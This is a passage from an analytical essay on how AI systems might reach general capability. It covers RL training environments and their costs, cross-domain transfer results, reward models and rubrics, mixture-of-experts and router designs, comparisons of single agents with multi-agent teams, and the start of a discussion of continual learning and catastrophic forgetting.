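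A task's difficulty matters because of the zeros in the table. If a model succeeds 2 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success. With groups of 64, the figure falls to 27 per cent, but each group takes eight times as much compute. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70 per cent.

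Reinforcement learning can make a rare success common, but the first success has to come from another source. When a model never succeeds at a task, developers usually have to show it how. Liu and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model's score stayed near zero in a simulated science laboratory even after extensive reinforcement learning. They first had to train it to imitate expert demonstrations.

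### The supply of environments

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling environments to meet these needs and reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The table gives typical prices from around that time.

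| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000 |
| One very complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| Computing power used on one task | about $2,400 |

The last figure comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480, and expected developers to use each task in five training runs. They concluded that it makes little sense to save money on the task itself, and predicted that laboratories would turn from cheap, automatically generated tasks to tasks that experts build by hand. All three work at Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

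A training task is much smaller than a task in the ordinary sense. Moving Mrs Shah's scan is one exercise in managing appointments, and a model may need many others before it can do that work. If ten thousand kinds of work each needed a thousand exercises at the prices above, the exercises would cost between $2 billion and $20 billion. OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion, so money might not be the main obstacle. Barber and Denain's interviewees said quality became harder to maintain as they hired more people to write tasks.

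Some developers have models do most of this work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes training on about 85,000 agent tasks. About 50,000 involved searching the web and 25,000 repairing software. Another 4,417 came from 1,827 environments that an agent had built by itself. To build each environment, the agent collected data on a subject such as travel, wrote tools for consulting the data, and invented a simple task with a solution and a program to check it. It then made the task harder step by step, adding tools where necessary. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

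One of these tasks was to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant. The limit on meal spending depended on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a short program can check one. DeepSeek deliberately chose tasks like this. The method therefore adds many tasks that a program can easily check and few that it can't, such as calming a frightened patient.

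A later DeepSeek report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes building environments from employees' coding sessions and from failures they had submitted. This makes the tasks more like real work, though mostly the work of people at a software company.

### Mechanize's proposal to copy existing software

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) proposed using existing software to supply tasks as plentiful as the text used in pretraining. In what they call replication training, a model gets a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves identically. The model's program is then checked against the original. Developers could start with small encryption tools and move on to websites, professional software and games.

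They estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person working without a break would need about six years to finish them. Using as much computing power for reinforcement learning as the largest models used for pretraining would require about a thousand times as much practice, or roughly 6,000 years of tasks. Allowing for uncertainty, they settled on about 10,000 years, which is close to their estimate of the human work behind a single large product such as Windows Server 2008.

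Copying a large program would give a model practice at following long instructions exactly, noticing its own mistakes and working for the equivalent of months. But Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are still laborious to write and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of anything. They also doubt that the method would lead to automating all work, because a model could become an excellent programmer and remain a poor manager. Nursing has no finished originals that a program could compare with a new attempt.

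### The dispute over training skill by skill

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the trade in environments is evidence against the view that AGI is close. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that AGI is not imminent unless models will soon learn on the job, as people do without first practising every piece of software they may need. If models will soon learn that way, there is no point in teaching them Excel in advance.

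Patel's best example is a biologist who had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody would pay to train a model for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task. Employers value people because they can learn such tasks from an explanation or a little practice. Jobs contain hundreds of these tasks, and they change from day to day.

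Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies need these skills only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to make a machine that learns properly. He finds it implausible that a system that cannot learn as well as a child would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades, and adds that an AI researcher does not need the PowerPoint skills that laboratories are paying for. The second is that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, during training, than separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

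Barnett and colleagues agree with him about the models of 2025. They write that reinforcement learning in a few specialised environments produces abilities that fail elsewhere. But they compare these models with language models before GPT-3, and expect training in thousands of varied environments to make the ability to act more general, as training on varied text did for language ability. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes a similar case, and argues that the environments must differ in their rules as well as their tasks. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes also varying the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

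Laboratories' purchases of training environments can't settle this disagreement. A company that believed its models would never generalise would buy environments for the most valuable skills, but so would a company that expected generalisation to come from variety. It would be more useful to know whether training in some environments reduces the training a model needs in the next. The comparison with text is also imperfect, because the text already existed, whereas somebody has to build each environment, and builders prefer tasks that a program can check.

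Patel wrote before GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat what they practised in training. But it doesn't address his point that the biologist needs a colleague that will still recognise her macrophages next month.

### Whether training in one field helps in others

Many researchers have tested part of this question by training a model in one field and testing it in others. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on 5,000 problems from a single field. The logic problems were about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles covered 36 other types. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

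| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training improved the maths score, but the model became good at logic problems only when it was trained on them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern across six fields, using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Training in other fields improved results in maths, code and science, but mostly not in logic, predicting what a program will do, or reading tables. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already included a lot of maths, code and science, so almost any further training brought out abilities the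 models already had.

The researchers also gave models many attempts at each problem. On competition maths, their trained 7-billion-parameter model was no more likely than the untrained one to find a correct answer at least once in 64 attempts. Training had mainly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. But on a type of logic puzzle that was probably rare in pretraining, the trained models solved problems that the untrained ones did not, so reinforcement learning also seems able to teach something new.

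Some of the apparent transfer probably comes from learning to present an answer properly, which may account for a large part of the 20-point gains. Yang and colleagues' model scored about 40 per cent on the maths test at the start of training, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the same untrained model at 71.6 per cent on the same test in a different set-up. On the science test, which has four options per question, the model began at about 10 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Yin and colleagues did find real improvement in their own experiments, where reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent of answers to about 20 per cent.

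Other experiments found losses outside the fields used for training. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 published models with the versions their developers had started from. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points in the training fields and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from one area at a time. Training on maths improved performance in code, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance in law, finance or medicine. Training on questions from such fields did improve performance in maths and code.

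Even the effect of maths training on coding depends on the details of the training. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training often made coding worse. When Cheng and colleagues restricted their maths problems to harder ones, the model's score on a competition test rose from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent, but its score on easy programming problems fell from 82.3 to 73.1 per cent.

The training method also affects how well a model performs on tasks it was not trained on. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on maths alone, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating a larger model's solutions. Both versions improved greatly at maths. On a test of following instructions, the reinforcement-learning version went from 69.2 to 70 per cent, while the imitation version fell to 42.3.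 On programming, the reinforcement-learning version rose from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent, while the imitation version fell to 21.9. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts, and Huan and colleagues found that it changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much less than imitation did.

Results on agent tasks matter more for automation than results on exam questions, and they are worse. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), maths training raised a science score from 42.7 to 58.5 per cent, more than science training did, but left the score on a tool-use test at about 50. Training on tool use raised that score to 59.1. When Liu and colleagues trained an agent on simulated household tasks, its success rate on those tasks rose by 47 points, but its success rate in a simulated online shop fell from 34.4 to 15.2 per cent. Training the agent to shop instead reduced its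 success rate on the household tasks from 25.8 to 10.8 per cent.

Liu and colleagues found an easy partial remedy, which was to add irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, such as a kitchen monitor showing a shopping page. An agent trained on household tasks this way scored 23.8 per cent on shopping tasks, still well below its starting score. An agent that practised pushing boxes around a grid kept more of its other abilities than one that practised realistic household tasks, so realism was not what preserved them.

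Training on several fields together usually avoids the worst losses. In *To Mix or To Merge*, one model trained on five fields scored about as well as five specialists merged into one, and needed 58 per cent of the computing time. It scored 60.7 for tool use, slightly above the specialist, so the other fields helped once the model had some practice with tools. Yang and colleagues found that mixing was best for science and logic. When they trained on one field after another, the order mattered a great deal. A model that learned maths and then science scored 41 per cent on science, compared with 25 per cent when the order was reversed.

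However, *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that a jointly trained model did clearly worse than separately trained models at maths, conversation and following instructions. It attributes this to interference that builds up over successive updates, as well as to conflicting gradients within a single update.

The few direct tests of training on varied tasks are mildly encouraging. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four coding environments did better on maths tests than one trained on 25,000 real problems of a single kind. *EnvScaler* (2026) used programs to generate environments with many tools. Training models to imitate successful work in these environments raised scores on three separate tests of tool use by 4 to 12 points. DeepSeek reports good results with tools that were not included in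 its model's reinforcement learning.

*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) reports the result closest to Patel's concern. A model that practised solving maths problems over several turns, with a teacher commenting on its attempts, also became better at using feedback on programming. Practice on programming likewise improved the use of feedback on maths. Patel says employers value people's ability to learn from an explanation, and the experiment suggests that models can acquire some of this ability as a general skill, at least within a conversation.

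None of these controlled experiments properly tests Barnett and colleagues' prediction, which is about thousands of environments, because they used at most a handful of fields and models far smaller than the leading ones. They do give reason to doubt that training on maths and code alone will produce a general agent. So far, transfer is strongest where pretraining had already prepared the model, so it may be weaker for tasks that depend on a hospital's own procedures, which are seldom in the training data.

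### Tasks with no clear check

When no program can check a result, developers can train a second model to score it. They ask people which of two responses they prefer, then train this reward model to predict those preferences. Yin and colleagues compared this method with exact checking, using the same small model and 5,000 prompts in each case. The maths column gives the percentage of correct answers. The conversation column gives the length-adjusted win rate against a reference model, as judged by a language model.

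| Training | Maths | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Maths problems with an exact checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Maths problems with a reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Conversations with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved maths almost as much as training on maths did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Models trained on exactly checked answers were much worse at conversation than those trained on it, even when they had 46 times as many prompts. This is encouraging for a single system, because training on tasks without an answer key need not harm performance on tasks that have one. But a language model judged the conversations, so the gain there may partly reflect what such models score highly.

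A reward model gives one overall score with no reasons. A rubric divides quality into separate questions. For a discharge letter, these might include whether it names every drug and dose, lists the symptoms that should bring the patient back, and avoids medical jargon. A language model answers each question, and the reward is the weighted share of points earned. DeepSeek scored some of its search tasks this way. *QUEST* (2026) used rubrics arranged as trees, both to generate research tasks and to train agents on them. Its largest model had the best overall results among recent open agents on eight tests. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) combined rubrics with simulated environments to train small agents.

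Rubrics work best when an expert can recognise good work by looking at it. A doctor can read a discharge letter and see that a dose is missing. Teaching is harder to grade this way because the result is what a pupil can do weeks later. A lesson can score well on a rubric for clear explanations and correct examples, but may still leave the class confused. Management is harder still. Reorganising a ward may take a year to show its effects, by which time staff, patients and budgets have also changed.

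Scoring real outcomes instead would be difficult because the method compares several attempts from the same starting point. Developers can reset a booking system between attempts, but they can't return a frightened patient to the moment before first meeting a nurse. They can replace the patient with a language model that plays one, and Mechanize has said that it wants to simulate whole jobs, including long tasks without clear criteria for success. An agent trained this way would learn what calms the simulated patient, but someone would still have to test whether the same words calm people on a real ward. The test would have to be repeated for pupils, employees and anyone else the simulation was meant to represent.

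## Combining specialised models and tools

Training one model on several fields at once sometimes left it worse than separate specialists. Engineers can avoid this by assigning different work to parts of a single network, to complete models, or to agents that share a job, and one product can combine all three. For example, when an investor asks an AI service for a report on a supermarket chain, a router may pick the model, the model may start several agents, and another router inside each agent's network may pick which parameters process each token.

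### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of each layer. A mixture of experts replaces some of those layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few experts for each token. Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced the modern version in 2017, and Kaiser and colleagues used it in their eight-task network.

If x is the list of numbers that represents a token, the layer's output is

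y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σ exp(hⱼ),

where both sums include only the k experts with the highest scores. Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its share of the result. Its score is hᵢ = wᵢ · x, where wᵢ is a list of router parameters.

Suppose the token is "margin", in a sentence about the supermarket's profits. Four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, and k is 2. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the top expert gets a share of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 and the second gets 0.27. The other two experts do no computation for this token, so a model can have many more parameters than it uses on any one token.

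Gradient descent trains the router together with the experts, so nobody has to list tasks or assign them to experts. However, an expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster and then gets even more. Developers usually counter this with a penalty for uneven use.

A mixture of experts is mainly a way to make one general model larger with relatively little extra computation. The word "expert" is misleading. When the French company Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious specialisation by subject. The router sent biology and philosophy texts to much the same experts, and its choices seemed to depend more on syntax than on topic.

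### Model routers

A model router sends each whole request to one of several models, usually to save money. ChatGPT began to work this way in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model.

A simple rule is to choose the model m with the highest value of

v · pₘ(x) − cₘ,

where pₘ(x) is the estimated probability that model m will answer request x correctly, v is the value of a correct answer, and cₘ is the cost of running the model. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, a small model costs 1 cent and a large one costs 20 cents. If the investor asks for last year's revenue, the probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.99. The small model then scores 0.96 and the large one 0.79, so the router picks the small one. If the investor asks whether profits will last, and the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, the large model wins by 0.40 to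 0.29.

Estimating p before seeing an answer is difficult because models can fail at tasks that look almost identical to ones they do well. Pan and colleagues calculated a large gain from choosing the best of 32 models' answers, but achieving it requires knowing which answer is best. A router also can't help with a request that none of its models can handle.

### How a team of agents writes a financial report

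An orchestrator divides a job instead of passing it on whole. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. For the supermarket chain, the work might be divided as follows.

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and splits it up.
2. Agent B searches for news about the chain and for its official filings.
3. Agent C reads the filings and extracts the key figures, such as revenue of $480 million one year and $504 million the next.
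4. Agent D writes and runs a program to analyse the figures, and finds that revenue grew by 5 per cent.
5. Agent A combines the results into a report and sends it to the investor.

In this example no single agent has all the skills the report needs, but the team does.

The agents also depend on one another. If agent C misreads 504 as 540, agent D's program will run without error and return growth of 12.5 per cent, and agent A will write a fluent paragraph about it. A correct figure can also mislead. If the second year had 53 weeks and agent C leaves out the footnote about this, agent D cannot adjust for the extra week and find that growth over a comparable period was only about 3 per cent.

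Wang's old objection to hybrid systems was that the parts would not fit together. Agents that exchange ordinary language fit together more easily than a speech recogniser and a planner did. Developers have also agreed on common formats, such as the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools, and Tomašev and colleagues think these standards may matter as much as the skills of the individual agents. A shared format ensures that one agent can read another's message, but somebody still has to make sure the message includes the necessary details, such as footnotes.

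### The case for a collective AGI

Some researchers expect general intelligence to come from a network like this rather than from one model. In 2019 Eric Drexler described a framework called Comprehensive AI Services. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each with a bounded task, than from a single agent. One of the services would be to develop new ones, so the collection could keep growing.

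Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Agents would pass each task to the agent with the best skill or tool for it, and break up tasks that none could do alone. Part of the argument is that the best models cost too much for most purposes, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and this demand supports many specialised agents. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, and it might arrive without anyone noticing. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive work.

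They would also accept, in a weaker sense, a network that hires people for narrow expert tasks or physical work, provided that the AI agents set the objectives. That may be sensible for their work on safety, since such a network could be powerful and hard to control. But it makes little sense for automation, because inserting a cannula is not automated if the network pays a nurse to do it.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, likewise suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their view that such a society's intelligence will lie in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold", meaning the arrangements that connect the agents. They add that a good scaffold can often beat a single model that is nominally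 smarter. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts that the quality of the output may not depend on whether a person or a machine fills a role. He still wants a named person to be responsible for the whole system, because somebody has to answer for the investor's report if it is wrong.

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), also from DeepMind, lists coordination as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical approaches and AI that improves itself.

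In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that a collection of specialists can count as intelligent. David Krakauer and two co-authors had argued that intelligence means doing more with less, by applying a few deep ideas widely, and that "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" would not qualify. Kilov replies that most human expertise would not qualify either. Neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart patients, and chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. In one experiment, people read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting up his army, then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation. Only 3 of 15 found the matching solution, aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, without a hint. Kilov concludes that if people count as intelligent, an "archipelago of experts" should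 too.

This works better as an argument about the word "intelligence" than as a plan for automation. The studies show that learned skills transfer poorly, although in one version of the radiation experiment everyone solved the problem once the researchers told them to use the story. A neurologist could also retrain in cardiology if necessary, whereas a set of specialised models with no model for cardiology would need someone to build one.

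*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes small language models that each master one field, with a small general model to divide questions among them. If asked to evaluate a new drug, the general model might send parts of the question to a legal specialist and a biochemical one. Each specialist would learn from exercises generated from a formal description of its field, such as a graph of medical facts and their relations. Belova and colleagues expect large energy savings, because only the relevant specialists would run. Owners could also update one specialist without retraining the rest.

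The savings are plausible, but the plan brings back much of the work that a universal system was supposed to remove, because someone has to describe each field formally and build a training course from that description. This is easier for mathematics, which already has formal languages, than for work such as calming frightened patients.

### Liao and colleagues' proof

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, try to prove that specialists must win. Their paper, from the machine-learning conference ICML, starts with the cost of sharing parameters. Let task k make up a share αₖ of the work, let θₖ be the best parameter values for that task alone, and let θ* be the compromise that a single model reaches. Its loss is then about

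L(θ*) ≈ Σ αₖ Lₖ(θₖ) + ½ Σ αₖ (θ* − θₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (θ* − θₖ),

where Hₖ describes how sharply the loss on task k curves around its best point. The terms with Lₖ are what separate specialists would achieve. The terms with Hₖ are the penalty for sharing, which grows as the best values for different tasks move apart and as small departures from them become more costly.

The algebra is sound, but the penalty is zero if one set of values is best for every task. A network with spare capacity can achieve this if its input identifies the task, as the extra parameter did in the earlier example with two losses. Liao and colleagues expect the penalty to grow as tasks become more varied. This is reasonable for a model of fixed size, but they next assume unlimited capacity.

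That part compares how quickly errors fall as the number of training examples, N, increases. It distinguishes the size of an input, D, from the number of ways inputs vary within a task, d. A photograph of a clock may have a million pixels, but if only the time changes, one number is enough to describe every photograph. Liao and colleagues estimate the error of a single model as N^(−1/D) and that of K specialists with a router as K · N^(−1/d), leaving out constants.

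The table uses a million examples, D = 100, d = 5 and ten specialists.

| Learner | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Single model that ignores the structure | N^(−1/D) | 0.87 |
| Ten specialists, simplified formula | K · N^(−1/d) | 0.63 |
| Ten specialists that divide the data equally | K · (N/K)^(−1/d) | 1.00 |
| Single model that exploits the structure | N^(−1/d) | 0.06 |

The specialists beat the single model only when they can exploit the low dimension d and the single model does not. A single model that also exploits d easily beats them. The simplified formula also assumes that every specialist trains on the whole dataset. In the fuller formula, from which Liao and colleagues derive the simplified one, each specialist trains only on its share. With these numbers, the specialists then do worse than even the single model that does not exploit d, though with enough data they would beat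 it again.

The factor K adds up all ten specialists' errors, although only one specialist handles any given request. Averaging the errors would give 0.10, which is far better than 0.87 but still worse than 0.06.

So the result depends on whether real models use the structure of their data, and the scaling law for language models suggests they do. With D = 100, ten times as much data would reduce the error by only about 2 per cent, whereas in Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the scaling law it reduces the data penalty by 57 per cent. The two formulas measure error differently, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is very large.

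The proof also depends on a nearly perfect router. Liao and colleagues estimate that the share of requests a neural router sends to the wrong specialist grows in proportion to √(K/M), where K is the number of specialists and M is the number of examples used to train the router. Going from 10 specialists to 1,000 would make mistakes ten times as common unless developers had a hundred times as many routing examples. Each mistake would also do more harm, because narrower specialists are less useful outside their fields. Liao and colleagues conclude that there is a best number of specialists, and suggest that agents can collect unlimited routing examples as they work. That may be true of software repairs, which a program can test immediately, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a report was right.

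They also show that the advantage shrinks as tasks overlap more and disappears when they overlap completely. Human tasks overlap a great deal. Almost all office work, for example, involves reading. They also treat a mixture of experts as an example of routing among specialists, so a single large model that uses one may already have much of the structure they recommend.

### Controlled comparisons of single agents and teams

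Experimental results are more mixed. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of team. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and about the same computing budget. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams discussed the task among themselves, and hybrid teams combined the two approaches.

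The table shows how the average scores of the worst and best kinds of team differed from the single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57 | +81 |
| Finding information on the web | −35 | +9 |
| Office tasks | −11 | +6 |
| Running commands on a computer | −19 | +2 |
| Repairing software | −15 | −2 |
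| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70 | −39 |

Teams of agents did well at financial analysis because its parts are largely separate. A single agent searched for one thing after another and covered too little, while a team could look at regulation, filings and news in parallel. Centralised teams scored 63 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for a single agent.

Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each depending on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. The recipe took only one search and every agent could already see the inventory, so neither job needed its own agent. The messages between agents also used up budget that a single agent could use for the task.

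Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. On office tasks, however, the single agent scored 63 per cent and decentralised teams still did slightly better. The formula Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explains just over a third of the variation in scores, although it picked the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases they held back. The two software tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team, so small differences in those tests mean little.

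The tendency matters because models keep improving. Once a single agent scores above about 55 per cent on financial analysis, an 81 per cent gain is impossible because it would take the score past 100 per cent. The experiment used no models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the best teams of 2025 may improve much less on the single agents of late 2026.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, suspected that many of the gains reported for teams of models came from extra computation, because a team usually produces more tokens than a single model. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, and asked questions that require combining several facts. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 39 per cent, and the best kind of team, in which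 two agents debated, averaged 38. At larger budgets, single agents were also the best or statistically level with the best. Teams beat single agents with a budget of only 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. The comparison was less even for Google's Gemini models, because several calls produced more visible reasoning than one call with the same nominal budget.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team's members derive from C. Then

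I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, and it may lose some, as when agent C left out the footnote.

The theorem compares a team with a single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read. Real models can overlook a fact in a long or cluttered document, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when this happens. The theorem also assumes that the material has already been gathered. Much of the work in a financial report is finding material, and agents searching in parallel may find more in the same time than a single agent would. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Teams are useful when a job divides into separate searches, but much less useful when a single chain of reasoning has to connect all the material.

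### Very large teams

In 2026 companies began to use far larger teams of agents. The economics blog Noahpinion, in its introduction to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Naam argues that more agents mostly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems falls off very quickly. He reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose to 124 times its earlier level, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6 times.

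A swarm of agents helps when each agent has some chance of solving the problem and there is a way to recognise a correct solution. If one agent has a 1 per cent chance and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 63 per cent. If the problem is beyond the model, adding agents doesn't help. Large swarms suit mathematics well because a proof checker can identify a successful attempt. An investor with a hundred conflicting forecasts of a supermarket's profits has no comparable way to tell which is right.

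### How errors build up between agents

If each of n hand-offs succeeds with probability p, and any failure spoils the result, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 hand-offs at 98 per cent each, the job's chance of success is only 67 per cent. A single agent also has to get many steps right, but a team adds the steps of explaining, summarising and combining.

If a checker catches and repairs nine out of ten failures, the failure rate of each hand-off falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the job succeeds 96 per cent of the time. In the supermarket report, agent A could ask agent C to quote the line that contains each figure, which would expose the misread 540. Liao and colleagues use their mathematics to support a similar recommendation, advising designers to put critics after long chains of agents and verification before critical decisions. They blame the failures of current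 teams on poor design.

Kim and colleagues estimated that coordination failures amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones, where the orchestrator checked the work. These estimates are based on the extra tokens that failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

However, a checker needs a source to check claims against. Agent A can compare a figure with the filing it came from, but it has no such source for the judgement that the chain's profits will last. If a checker shares the other agents' mistaken assumptions, it will approve the errors that follow from them.

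### Specialists or copies of one model

Agents A to D may all be the same model with different instructions. Tomašev and colleagues mention this possibility and see an advantage in it, since copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. Kim and colleagues built each team in their main comparison from a single model, as did Tran and Kiela. Those results therefore apply to dividing work among copies and leave open whether separately trained specialists can beat a general model.

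Copies of one general model can still differ in what they have read and which tools they can use. An agent that sees only the filings won't be distracted by the news, and ten copies can read ten filings at once. But their skill all comes from the same model. Developers could test whether a specialist adds anything more by replacing it with the general model, keeping the same tools and instructions, and checking whether the report gets worse.

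Copies are also poor at correcting one another. If three agents are each right 90 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 97 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90 per cent when they always make the same errors. Kelly and colleagues' results are closer to the second case, since the best models tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. Using models from different companies may help, but most of them failed the spatial puzzle, so they can share a weakness.

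AlphaFold, which LeCun and his co-authors cite in their case for specialisation, is a true specialist, and ordinary software supplies many more. Agent D's growth figure is reliable because a program does the arithmetic. A language model doesn't need to do calculations itself when it can use a calculator. Adding a tool takes little work and doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't damage other skills the way further training can.

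However, each tool or specialist covers work that somebody has already defined, and a trained specialist also needs its own data and measure of success. The range of other tasks a combined system can handle depends mainly on its most general component. For example, suppose a hospital's orchestrator has one agent for appointments and another for drip rates. If a visitor collapses in a corridor, the orchestrator has to detect that neither agent is suitable, then deal with the emergency itself or call on a more general model.

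## Learning new tasks after deployment

A hospital that installs a complete set of specialised agents in January will find gaps in it by June, because the work changes. The hospital buys a new infusion pump, a supplier renames its drugs, and a new ward manager wants the handover notes in a different order. Procedures also differ between hospitals. Developers can't train a model in advance on procedures that nobody has written yet, so a system meant to do every task has to learn some of them after deployment. Researchers call this continual learning, in which a model gains lasting skills or knowledge after its main training without losing the old ones.

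Companies normally fix a model's parameters before release and serve the same model to everyone. After six months, a newly hired nurse has learned where the supplies are, which alarms matter and how each doctor prefers to be called, and she does most of it without thinking. A model still starts each session with the parameters it had on its first day. According to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, models do everything "in their first hour on the job". Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* reports that, in the usual case, staff correct the prompt after a mistake, the same kind of mistake eventually comes back, and the system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

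There are good reasons for keeping a model's parameters fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if a model updated itself after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Well-meaning users would probably do damage too, because enough updates would make it forget its original training.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Gradient descent lowers the loss on the examples it is given, and nothing in the calculation preserves older skills. The earlier two-parameter example illustrates this. Let task A be operating the ward's old infusion pump, for which the model uses θ, and let task B be operating the new one, for which it uses θ + φ. With the same losses as before, the best value is 1 for the old pump and −1 for the new one, so training on both together reaches θ = 1 and φ = −2.

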